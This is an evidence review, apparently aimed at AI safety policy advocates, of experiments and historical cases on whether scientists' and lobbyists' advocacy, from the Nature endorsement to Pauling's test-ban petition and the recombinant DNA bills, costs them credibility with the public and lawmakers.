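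The demand for compulsory flu shots cut Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. None of the other demands detectably harmed it. The demands for both severe weather laws and the climate warning law raised it by 0.26 to 0.29 points, and the demand for binding climate measures left it almost unchanged.

Controversy alone can't explain the flu result. Readers rated the flu shot law 3.6 out of 5 for controversy and the binding climate law 3.5, yet only advocating the flu shot law did any harm. Perhaps people particularly resent laws about their own bodies. If so, a law that binds AI companies shouldn't provoke the same reaction, but the experiment didn't test this.

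Advocacy can slightly raise a scientist's credibility when hardly anyone objects to the demand. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment in which 996 Dutch adults read a text by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he was a "science arbiter", who answers a question with facts alone. In the other he was an "issue advocate", who also told readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. On the same nine qualities, the advocate scored slightly higher, mostly because readers thought he was more sensitive. Average scores in all versions were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7.

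It's unclear how much of that gain came from the advocacy, because the advocate's text was also more personal. Readers who worried less about climate change tended to find the advocate less credible than the arbiter, so even advocacy about gardening divided people somewhat. No more people felt called to act after reading the advocate's text than after reading the arbiter's.

The best counter-evidence is *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026). In its first study, 491 Americans each read about two environmental scientists. One was a self-described climate activist who attended rallies and wrote to parliamentarians, and the other explained research to the public "as a neutral expert". People rated the activist as slightly less competent (5.44 out of 7, versus 5.65 for the neutral expert) and slightly more hypocritical, but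 no less friendly or moral, and they agreed with both scientists' comments about equally.

This result is more relevant than most because writing to parliamentarians is close to what AI safety advocates do. But the activist also said that their research and activism were not strongly divided, and that their research was closely aligned with their politics. Readers might rate a scientist lower for saying that alone, and Thürmer and colleagues can't separate that effect from the effect of the letters and rallies.

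Their second study tested how 636 Americans reacted to civil disobedience by a scientist. It compared a scientist arrested for helping to block freight trains with one who only taught and did research. Confidence in the scientist's findings was 6.71 out of 10 for the arrested scientist and 8.15 for the other. Trust in other scientists in the same field was also lower in the arrest condition, at 5.13 out of 7 compared with 5.52. This is direct evidence that one scientist's conduct can reduce trust in colleagues who had no part in it, although the effect on them was smaller.

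### Endorsing a policy and endorsing a party

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested how this news affected 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Everyone then answered questions about *Nature*, the candidates and scientists in general. Zhang analysed the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump.

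Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* as much less well informed (by 0.85 standard deviations) and much less impartial (by 0.63). Zhang also offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, with *Nature* as one of the sources. Among Trump supporters, 37 percent of those who hadn't read about the endorsement asked for the *Nature* article, compared with about 23 percent of those who had. Reading about the endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* hardly rose, and there was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

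These are the main results of the experiments on a common scale:

| What the speaker did | Who judged | Change in standard deviations | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for binding climate measures | US adults | 0.0 | Beall and colleagues |
| Asked for compulsory flu shots | US adults | −0.27 | Beall and colleagues |
| Urged people to replace garden tiles | Dutch adults | about +0.2 | van Sebille and colleagues |
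| Attended rallies, wrote to politicians | US adults | −0.15 | Thürmer and colleagues |
| Got arrested at a blockade | US adults | −0.63 | Thürmer and colleagues |
| Endorsed Biden | Trump supporters | −0.85 | Zhang |
| Endorsed Biden | Biden supporters | +0.11 | Zhang |

The comparison is rough because some figures measure overall credibility and others only competence or being well informed. Across everyone in Zhang's analysis, the endorsement lowered trust by an average of about 0.27 standard deviations, no more than the demand for flu shots did. The endorsement differed in that nearly all of the loss was on one political side, which would be especially bad for advocates who need votes from both parties.

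A scientist who endorses a policy reveals what they think should happen, while one who endorses a party also reveals which side they are on in many other disputes, including ones unrelated to the science. Zhang explains the difference from Kotcher's results using Donner's idea that advocacy lies on a continuum and becomes riskier as it involves more of the speaker's own values. Telling people how to vote is close to the far end of this continuum, well beyond recommending a policy.

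The endorsement reduced trust most among Trump supporters who hadn't expected it. The drop was two to three times as large for those who thought *Nature* was not at all likely to have endorsed anyone as for those who were sure it had. This fits people updating their view of the source on new information, as in Bayes' rule, and not just reacting to the mention of politics. It also suggests that a group known for neutrality has more to lose from taking sides than one already seen as partisan.

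Scientists can reveal their party leanings without endorsing a candidate. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, found that 44 percent of about 98,000 American academics on Twitter had taken a side on at least one of five political topics between 2016 and 2022. They then showed 1,700 Americans fictional profiles of academics whose posts, based on real tweets, revealed different political leanings. People found strongly Republican scientists 39 percent less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11 percent less credible. The penalties were 9 percent for moderate Republicans and 7 percent for moderate Democrats. The main results held up in a second sample of 2,000.

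The penalties depended heavily on who was judging. Democrats trusted Democratic-leaning scientists about as much as neutral ones, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists. Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 135 journalists, who rated Republican scientists 33 percent less credible than neutral ones. The penalty for Democratic scientists was 5 percent, which could have been chance. It was probably smaller because many of the journalists were liberal.

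In a further test, Alabrese and colleagues used only economists, to keep the speaker's expertise constant, and separated sharing research on a politically charged topic from showing a political affiliation. Republicans gave less credibility to economists who only shared research that conflicted with their views, and even less if the economist also seemed left-wing. So scientists who talk about a topic that people already associate with one party can lose some credibility even if they don't show support for that party.

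The 2017 March for Science, a series of rallies in support of research, is a real-world example. The organisers didn't endorse a party, but Kotcher's co-author warned beforehand in The Conversation that people might see the march as a protest against Trump or Republicans in general. According to Thürmer and colleagues, surveys just before and after the rallies found that liberals' attitudes to scientists had improved and conservatives' had worsened.

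For AI safety advocates, this supports Green-Lowe's advice to get co-sponsors from both parties, and suggests that doing so matters more than moderating the request. A scientist who asks for compulsory audits probably loses little trust as long as audits aren't associated with either party. If audits became a Democratic cause, the scientist could lose a lot of trust among Republicans by making the same request, however politely.

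### From the public to a legislator's office

All these experiments tested members of the public or journalists, not lawmakers. Lawmakers might react more strongly to a scientist who takes sides, because they have stronger party loyalties than most people, or less strongly, because they are used to dealing with partisan groups. Only experiments on lawmakers and their aides can settle this.

Lawmakers also expect visitors to want something. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, who led some people to believe that climate scientists mostly aim to inform and others to believe that they mostly aim to persuade. A persuasive message raised trust among people who expected persuasion and lowered it among people who expected information. If aides respond in the same way, they should mind a direct request from a lobbyist less than the public minds one from a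 professor. An advocate who presented herself as a neutral expert and then asked for a law would risk losing their trust.

That result favours being open about one's aims, but the two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists who publicly acknowledge their values can lose some credibility, depending partly on whether the listener shares those values.

Most of the experiments concerned climate or the environment, and none featured an AI researcher. Americans were already divided by party over climate change, so a demand for climate policy may seem partisan in a way that a demand for AI audits doesn't. But some AI safety advocates warn that everyone might die, which is a more extreme message than a professor's recommendation to remove garden tiles. None of the experiments tested how a prediction of extinction affects credibility.

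The speakers were also scientists, and readers mostly thought well of them even after they advocated. Many AI safety advocates are campaigners or policy staff, who don't start with that goodwill.

Finally, each participant formed an opinion of a stranger from a page or less of text. Zhang couldn't say whether the loss of trust in *Nature* would last a week or a year. An aide may meet the same advocate over several years, so a bad first impression could fade, or it could prevent a second meeting. Aides can also ask other experts about an advocate, and those experts may be less forgiving than the public. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes a scientist's credibility with the public from their credibility with other scientists, who are the only people able to judge the work. The experiments on readers measured only credibility with the public.

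## Experiments on how lawmakers respond to experts and campaigners

A few researchers have run experiments on lawmakers. They typically arrange for an organisation to contact some legislators and not others, or to contact them in different ways, then compare how the legislators behave. If contact causes backlash, the contacted legislators should be less interested or less supportive than the rest.

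### Emails about AI to state legislators

In late 2021 Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, ran what seems to be the only field experiment of this kind on AI policy. With a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed nearly every US state legislative office, more than 7,300 in total. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) compares three kinds of email. One told a story, one gave expert information with a fact sheet, and one only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics and social effects. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

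All the emails invited the office to an online seminar for state legislators that December. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the seminar, or attended it. Engagement was 28 percent higher among offices that got expert information, and 34 percent higher among those that got a story, than among offices that only got the introduction. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better.

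These gains are relative. If 5 percent of the offices that got the introduction had engaged, a 34 percent increase would raise that to 6.7 percent, and the great majority would still have ignored the email.

Schiff and Schiff report that legislators engaged as much with the ethical version as with the economic one, regardless of party. Offices in states that hadn't passed an AI law were more likely to engage, which suggests that legislators welcome information most when they have little of it. AI policy looked bipartisan at the time, but *How new issues become polarized*, which includes a survey of 129 state legislators, examines whether it will stay that way.

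In the experiment, emails about AI's effects, including its harms, drew more interest than an email about the sender. If the split was even, about 2,400 offices received each kind of email, so the experiment would probably have detected a large effect in the opposite direction. It can't show whether contact itself annoys lawmakers, because the comparison group was also contacted. Clicks are also a poor measure of annoyance.

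The emails were also mild, offering information and a seminar with no request to support a law. The experiment took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when a state legislator's office probably received few emails about AI. By late 2026, such an email competed with far more messages about AI, and many of its readers already had an opinion on the subject.

### Briefings from a neutral source

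Cosponsoring a bill publicly commits a legislator to it, whereas clicking on a link takes an aide almost no effort. Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, measured cosponsorship in an experiment in a Southern state legislature in 2015, which he describes in the Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). With the approval of the speaker's office, he became an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, and met about 75 legislators. He had prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each legislator. Each meeting involved about 15 minutes of discussion and a short written report.

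*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports that legislators picked for a briefing on a bill were 60 percent more likely to cosponsor it. Few legislators cosponsored any given bill to begin with, so the increase was about 5 percentage points, or roughly one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators picked.

Zelizer's briefing on one bill criticized it for a drafting flaw, and the legislators he briefed became less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it. The result shows that the method could detect a fall in support, and that legislators responded to unfavorable briefings as well as favorable ones. It isn't backlash, because the criticism had the effect one would expect.

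The briefings didn't persuade legislators who were already unlikely to support a bill. In his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) concludes that information influences legislators most on bills they are already ideologically inclined to support. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mostly help their existing allies.

Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 and used data from both years to study legislators who shared an office suite with someone he had briefed. The effect on these office-mates was about 60 percent as large as the effect on the legislators he briefed. Zelizer had a desk in one of the suites and noticed that the assistants, who sat in a common room, talked all day. If a good opinion of a bill spreads this way, a bad opinion of an advocate presumably can too, though Zelizer didn't test that.

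Zelizer's experiment could have missed offence caused by his briefings. He compared legislators' support for bills he had briefed them on with the same legislators' support for bills he hadn't. If a legislator found him irritating and became less keen on veterans' bills in general, support would have fallen for all 16 bills, and comparing the four briefed bills with the other twelve wouldn't have revealed it. He was also unusually unlikely to offend, since he worked for the legislators and gave them nonpartisan research.

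### Evidence that contradicts a party's position

Legislators might resent expert evidence when it contradicts their party's beliefs. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested this with a national survey of local and state policymakers. The 690 respondents, who included some legislative staffers, answered questions about needle exchanges for drug users, bans on genetically modified food, and rent control. On each issue, a randomly chosen group first read one sentence giving the conclusion of experts at several universities. The sentences said that needle exchanges don't increase drug use, that genetically modified food is safe to eat, and that rent control doesn't increase the overall supply of affordable housing.

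On a scale from 0 to 100, the sentence moved policy preferences towards the experts' findings by 9 points on rent control, 8 on modified food and 4 on needle exchanges, though the shift on needle exchanges could easily be chance. Democrats mostly favoured rent control, but the evidence against it lowered their support by about 6 points, a borderline result. Republicans supported needle exchanges less than Democrats did, and their average support rose by about 2 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

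No party moved away from the experts on average on any issue, as it would have in a backlash. Lee puts the uncertainty around each overall figure at about 6 points in either direction, so a backlash of more than about 2 points is unlikely even on needle exchanges, where the evidence had the least effect. The results for each party are less precise and could hide a small backlash. For instance, 14 percent of Republicans strongly supported needle exchanges without the sentence and 10 percent did with it, although their average support didn't fall.

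In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran Lee's code on his data and got almost exactly the published results. This makes a calculation error unlikely but adds no new evidence. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a more recent experiment with local officials across the US, which also found that strong evidence can change their attitudes.

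These results are reassuring for someone who wants to tell a politician an unwelcome fact. They are less relevant to someone asking for a law, because the sentences contained a finding but no request. The respondents had also agreed to take a survey, so they were probably more patient than an aide would be with an uninvited visitor.

### The same information from a lobbyist

Advocates for AI safety laws are more like lobbyists than caucus interns. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments, run between 2016 and 2018, in which real lobbyists gave legislators information about pending bills. None had a detectable effect.

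The first took place in the same Southern legislature. A disabled veteran who had interned there and now campaigned for veterans briefed randomly chosen legislators in person. He briefed each of them on four of 16 veterans' bills. A caucus staffer, the same one as in the 2015 experiment and so presumably Zelizer himself, gave other legislators the same information. The veteran was well connected and met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him.

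The other three experiments took place in a Northern legislature with high salaries and year-round sessions. In two of them, a private college's lobbyist sent legislators a research sheet about one of two budget items, either aid for graduate students or building grants for colleges. In the last, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed legislators about student aid. The researchers measured whether legislators tweeted their support.

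This table gives the share of legislators who publicly supported each measure. The difference is an estimate adjusted for how popular each bill was. The last column gives the range of true effects reasonably consistent with the data, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Experiment | Comparison group | Lobbied group | Difference (points) | Plausible range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
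| Veterans' bills, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 | −5.3 to +2.9 |
| College funding, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 | −4.1 to +1.3 |
| College funding, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 | −4.2 to +2.4 |
| Student aid, 2018 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | none |

The results of the first three experiments are consistent with both no effect and a modest amount of harm. The lobbied group did slightly worse in all three, which could reflect mild backlash, but three differences would all point the same way one time in four by chance alone. Averaging the differences, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a fall of 1.2 points with a margin of error of about 1.9. This average is rough because the experiments measured different things and two of them involved mostly the same people.

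The experiments were too small to rule out backlash large enough to matter to an advocate. In the first, the lobbying could have cut cosponsorship by about a third without producing a clear result. In the second and third, so few legislators tweeted that the lobbying could plausibly have eliminated their public support entirely. The last experiment couldn't have detected backlash of any size, because nobody in the comparison group tweeted and support can't fall below zero.

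The comparison groups make offence even harder to detect. In both college funding experiments, every legislator got an email asking for a tweet about each of two budget items, and then got the research sheet for only one of them. A legislator who was tired of the lobbyist might have ignored both requests, leaving no difference between them. The veterans' experiment included legislators whom neither the advocate nor the staffer was assigned to brief. But about a quarter of the decisions in its comparison group came from legislators assigned to the advocate, on the bills he wasn't supposed to discuss. If he put them off veterans' bills altogether, support in the comparison group would have fallen too.

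Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists, because the staffer seemed to have more success with the same material. This is plausible and fits the idea that credibility depends on what a speaker seems to want, but the evidence from this experiment is thin. Legislators briefed by the staffer cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills, but the staffer had by chance been assigned some especially popular bills. Adjusting for that reduced the gain from the staffer's briefings to 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6. The adjusted gap between the staffer and the advocate was about 5 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that big roughly one time in six.

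Lobbying might have had no effect for other reasons. The bills had already been drafted, so the lobbyists were too late to help write them. Camp and colleagues also note that the same message can appeal to some legislators and put off others, which would hide both reactions in the average. The college lobbyist also insisted on contacting a handful of party leaders regardless of the experiment, so the experiments left out some of the people whose opinions mattered most.

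Camp and colleagues summarise two earlier trials that also suggest information alone does little to win lawmakers' support. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, legislators' public support for a budget item rose by 12 points when a lobbyist took their staffers to dinner, but not when the lobbyist made the same pitch in the capitol building. In experiments like these, failing to persuade lawmakers seems more common than provoking a backlash.

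### A story that put legislators off

One experiment did find that a group of legislators who received a message reacted worse than legislators who received none. For *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021), Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues surveyed state legislators in late 2019 about public spending on childcare. They invited all 7,387 with a working email address and analysed 623 responses.

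A randomly chosen group read nothing. Another read a plain argument for three policies, including childcare subsidies for parents. A third read a story that included the same argument, about Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver who couldn't find affordable care for their two small children. The last group read both the plain argument and a shorter version of the story. Everyone then rated the policies and said how likely they were to discuss them with colleagues, introduce them for debate, or ask a staffer for a brief.

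On a seven-point scale, legislators who read only the story were 0.36 points (about 0.23 standard deviations) less willing to act than those who read nothing. Their support for the policies was 0.27 points lower, though that difference could have been due to chance. The plain argument had no detectable effect on either measure.

The fall in willingness to act was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). The study compared each of three messages with the group that read nothing, on two main outcomes, for a total of six comparisons. If these were independent, at least one would look this strong by chance about a quarter of the time. But the story also made legislators agree more with arguments against the policies, such as the claim that the spending is wasteful. That result was somewhat stronger statistically, so the backlash may well be real, though small.

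The same story and argument had worked on the general public in a separate study that autumn, where the story raised support for the policies among Americans of both parties. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators read such stories more sceptically because they use stories strategically themselves, have budgets to consider and have often debated childcare before. The difference in results suggests that lawmakers may not react to an advocate as the public does.

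By comparison, Schiff and Schiff's stories about AI drew more interest than a bare introduction. Both results can be right, because a legislator may click on a vivid story out of curiosity and still be no more willing to introduce a bill. The topics also differed, since childcare was an old partisan dispute and AI in 2021 was new to most state legislators. As AI becomes a familiar and contested issue, the childcare result may become the better guide to how legislators will respond.

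### Researchers in Congress and protests on television

Most of these trials involved state legislators, but Max Crowley and colleagues (2021) worked with the US Congress in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*. They randomly assigned roughly a hundred congressional offices to a programme that linked them with researchers on child and family policy or to a comparison group. Offices in the programme afterwards valued research more for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced made more use of research.

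The linked offices did better than the others on these measures. With around fifty offices in each group, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large changes, of more than half a standard deviation, so slight irritation in a few offices could have gone unnoticed. The programme also aimed to answer questions that offices already had. An advocate who arrives with a demand is in a more awkward position, but advocates could copy part of the approach by first asking what an office is working on.

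In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news items about a protest. They varied the size of the crowd and how respectable, united and committed the protesters seemed. The politicians then said how important the issue was, what position they took on it and what they intended to do.

The size and unity of a protest moved politicians towards the protesters' side more consistently than its other features did. This suggests that politicians treat a protest partly as information about how many people care and whether they agree. A disunited movement, like the one Arnold and Toner described in AI governance, may therefore lose influence without offending anyone.

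However, all the politicians saw a protest, so the experiment can't show whether protesting is better or worse than not protesting. A small, divided march had less influence than a large, united one, but it might still have helped a little or done harm. The politicians also saw the protest in a news item about events elsewhere, and they might react differently if protesters blocked their own offices.

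### Strong demands, repeated pressure and reputation

None of these experiments compared a strong demand with a mild one, the comparison AI safety advocates most need. The lobbyists in Camp and colleagues' trials asked for help with veterans' benefits and college funding. They came closest to a conflict with industry over a bill encouraging employers to give veterans paid leave on Veterans Day, which business groups opposed. None of the trials included a request to license or ban a technology, or a warning about human extinction.

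This gap probably exists because a field experiment needs an organisation that will put its name to every version of the message, and few organisations want to send half of Congress something they suspect will annoy it. Researchers therefore mostly get to test messages that somebody expected to work.

There is little evidence on repeated contact. Because the college lobbyist contacted mostly the same legislators in 2016 and 2017, Camp and colleagues could check whether two years of research sheets had more effect than one. Legislators who got the sheet on a budget item in both years supported it half as often as those who got it in neither, 1.2 percent of the time compared with 2.4. But each group had only 85 cases, so the difference is one expression of support versus two. Zelizer's dissertation instead concludes that legislators seem to respond to repeated messages, but the repetition it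 studied was a briefing followed by a colleague's example, which is much gentler than weekly calls from a campaign.

The experiments also reveal almost nothing about an advocate's later reputation. They recorded clicks, cosponsorships, tweets and opinions about policy, mostly soon after a single contact. None tested whether a legislator would meet the same person again or believe the next thing that person said. Lee asked officials whether they thought the relevant researchers were biased towards a party, but he asked before showing them the evidence, so their answers can't show whether seeing it made them trust the researchers less.

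In a better experiment, an organisation could write to legislative offices asking for a meeting, with half the letters proposing compulsory audits of AI companies and the other half a ban on superintelligence. A few months later, it could ask the same offices for a second meeting about something uncontroversial. The first round of replies would measure access, and the second would measure whether the bolder request had done lasting damage.

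Congress may have too few offices for this kind of experiment to work well. Suppose 10 percent of offices would agree to a meeting about audits. If researchers split all 535 members' offices evenly between requests about audits and requests about a ban, they could reliably detect a penalty for proposing the ban only if it cut the acceptance rate to about 4 percent. To detect a fall to 8 percent, they would need about 3,200 offices in each group, or 6,400 in total, which is most of the state legislators in the country. A penalty that small could still matter to an organisation that depends on a few dozen meetings a year, but advocates would have to judge it from less rigorous evidence.

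## Earlier campaigns by scientists and citizens' groups

Past campaigns fill some of the gaps the experiments leave. Their demands were often large, lawmakers had years to react, and archives record what happened to the people who made them. But each campaign happened only once, so it's much harder to tell what caused the result.

### The atomic scientists

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Harry Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill quickly. It would have put all forms of atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts. According to the American Physical Society, breaking its secrecy rules could have led to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, testified for the bill. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that several eminent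 physicists found the bill acceptable, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had "some misgivings".

Many scientists at the project's laboratories in Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were appalled. With the war over, they wanted to exchange research freely again without the military in charge. They asked Congress to stop a bill that the president, the Army and some of their own wartime bosses supported. Some wanted much more, including the chemist Harold Urey, who favoured a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons, as TIME reported. According to TIME's *The Atomic Age*, some scientists even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

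Even so, the House committee in charge started rewriting the bill after receiving a flood of protests, and Truman withdrew his support. On December 20 Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new committee on atomic energy, introduced a substitute bill. According to Atomic Archive, Groves opposed it because he thought it gave too little weight to security and the military.

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which grew out of McMahon's bill, in August 1946. It put a civilian commission in charge, as the scientists had wanted, though Congress had added a committee to represent the military. The scientists mostly failed to win the openness they had sought. The act kept strict secrecy and allowed the death penalty for anyone who passed on atomic secrets in order to injure the United States.

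The Federation of American Scientists, which the campaigners founded in November 1945, describes itself in *Our History* as "instrumental" in passing the Act, but several legislators also opposed the original bill, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's history of the period. The scientists also had unusual advantages. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes a description of them as "awesome creatures" for having built the bomb, and there was no private atomic industry to lobby against them.

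The federation survived the fight and had nearly 2,500 members by 1948. Edward Condon, an allied physicist who had advised McMahon's committee and ran the National Bureau of Standards, fared worse. In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated suspected Communists, called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". It never showed that he had given away any secrets, and the Truman administration kept him in his job. The House committee targeted many people with left-wing contacts, so the attack may have had little to do with the 1945 campaign. Still, his case shows that some legislators can attack an expert whose advice others sought two years earlier.

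### Linus Pauling's petition

In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling, who had already won a Nobel Prize, gave the United Nations a petition for an immediate international agreement to stop nuclear tests. The 9,235 scientists who signed it included 37 Nobel laureates. A petition is a mild way to ask for something, but Pauling wanted the United States to give up part of its weapons programme during the Cold War.

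In June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee called Pauling to testify and demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures. *Anti-Test Campaign*, a press report from Washington, says he refused because he expected the senators to use the names for reprisals. He could have gone to jail for contempt of Congress, according to *Linus Carl Pauling* (1960) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He never did, but the subcommittee questioned him again in October and published a report the following year. Oregon State University's archive holds the report and the rebuttal Pauling was still writing in 1965. The subcommittee called him "the number one scientific name" in nearly every major activity of the "Communist peace offensive", according to Past Daily.

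Senator Thomas Dodd, who led the questioning, denied that the demand itself was the problem. In *The Case of Dr. Pauling* (1960), a letter to a newspaper, he wrote that many Americans shared Pauling's general position on testing and that it was "in some measure" the administration's own. He said the subcommittee only wanted to know whether Communists had helped organise the petition. Pauling's defenders didn't believe this. The Harvard Crimson's *Men of Good Will* (1960) called the inquiry "persecution", and the same senators seem unlikely to have investigated a petition in favour of more tests. Still, Dodd's letter suggests that suspicion about Pauling's associates hurt him more than the size of his request.

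Pauling also lost some credibility over a factual claim. TIME complained that he had said "without qualification" that more tests would cause more children to be born with serious defects, although scientists hadn't settled the question. A more careful advocate could have avoided this criticism without asking for less.

If the subcommittee's investigation of Pauling discredited the test ban, it didn't do so for long. In May 1963 Dodd, who had conducted the investigation, joined Senator Hubert Humphrey in introducing a resolution supporting a ban on tests in the atmosphere and oceans. That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Pauling's campaign wasn't the only reason for the treaty. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, many other groups had campaigned against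 testing, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments.

Pauling's standing remained mixed. He received the 1962 Nobel Peace Prize, announced in October 1963 on the day the treaty took effect. *Life* magazine called the award "a weird insult from Norway". He left the California Institute of Technology soon afterwards, following years of friction there over his politics.

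### Oppenheimer's security clearance

Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, is the strongest example of an expert who suffered for his policy advice. After the war he chaired the main committee of scientists advising the government on atomic weapons, and in 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the programme anyway.

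In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that the atomic scientists had fought to create, suspended his clearance. A three-member board heard the case for about four weeks in the spring of 1954 and voted two to one against restoring it. The commission agreed, four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

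The Atomic Energy Commission's hearing transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, and its published decisions leave it unclear exactly why he lost his security clearance. The original charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and the hearing board's majority called his conduct on that subject "sufficiently disturbing" to count against him. The commission's majority dropped this reason and relied instead on his associations with Communists and on false statements he had made to security officers, some of which he admitted. His unwelcome advice and his lying probably both contributed, so an advocate today could read the case as a warning about either.

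The executive branch took away Oppenheimer's clearance, which Congress couldn't have done directly. Congress did have a link to the case, because William Borden, who wrote the letter that set it off, had until recently been the senior aide on the congressional committee for atomic energy. Oppenheimer was vulnerable because his influence depended on access that officials could withdraw. Most AI safety campaigners have no clearance or government contract to lose, though a scientist who tests AI models for the government might.

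Caution didn't protect Oppenheimer from losing his security clearance. He had been willing to accept the May-Johnson bill while more junior colleagues fought it in public, and he gave his advice on the hydrogen bomb in secret. He lost the argument over the bomb four years before he lost his clearance, so losing his clearance can't explain that defeat. Senators attacked Pauling, but the nuclear test ban he wanted then made progress. In these cases at least, the harm to the advocate is a poor guide to whether his policy suffered.

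The harm to one expert can still affect later policy by frightening others into silence. Historians can find the scientists who testified, but it's much harder to count the ones who saw what happened to Oppenheimer and decided not to. In 2022, long after his death, the US energy secretary cancelled the 1954 decision.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered bacterium could escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. Researchers held off until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned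 those rules into formal guidelines in June 1976.

These scientists appealed to each other rather than to Congress, and at least one senator resented it. *Germ Line Gene Editing* quotes Edward Kennedy's complaint that the people at Asilomar were making public policy "in private". The alarm soon spread to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the mayor asked whether Harvard's work was the answer to "Dr. Frankenstein's dream" and the city passed its own rules. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills in Congress between 1976 and 1979, while Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) counts sixteen by 1978. Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission of eleven people, most of them not biologists, to license laboratories.

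By then many of the scientists who had raised the alarm thought the danger was much smaller than they had feared, and lobbied against the bills. Sullivan's *Legislating the Laboratories* reported in 1977 that 277 participants at two scientific conferences had signed protests. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* describes a coalition of more than two dozen scientific groups whose leaders met Kennedy to object to the new bureaucracy and the power it gave non-scientists. The biologist Harlyn Halvorson, one of those leaders, thought the effort hadn't achieved much, because Kennedy's committee kept most of what they disliked.

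The scientists were not especially tactful. Berg told a California legislator that he was "insulted and dismayed" by a state bill. A liberal political group compared the federal proposals to the Soviet Union's suppression of genetics under Trofim Lysenko. The Communist Party had imposed Lysenko's false theories on biologists. Sullivan thought the comparison was questionable because Congress wanted to judge safety rather than scientific truth.

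Two documents from the period show how congressional aides felt about the lobbying. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the House subcommittee on health, wrote that most objections from outside Congress, "at least the most vocal", came from scientists who didn't understand administrative law. Chira's *Playing to Win* reported that Harvard's lobbyists had irritated many aides, one of whom called them "extraordinarily aggressive". Another aide called the House bill "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form" because it included the federal override of local rules that Harvard wanted.

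This is unusually direct evidence that a campaign can cause offence and still get what it wants. The aides even kept giving Harvard access. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that a House chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a later bill. Staffers said the draft had procedural errors, so another congressman had it replaced, but the replacement restored the strong override. Congress might have been less patient with a small advocacy group. Harvard had expertise that Congress needed and was going to be around for a long time.

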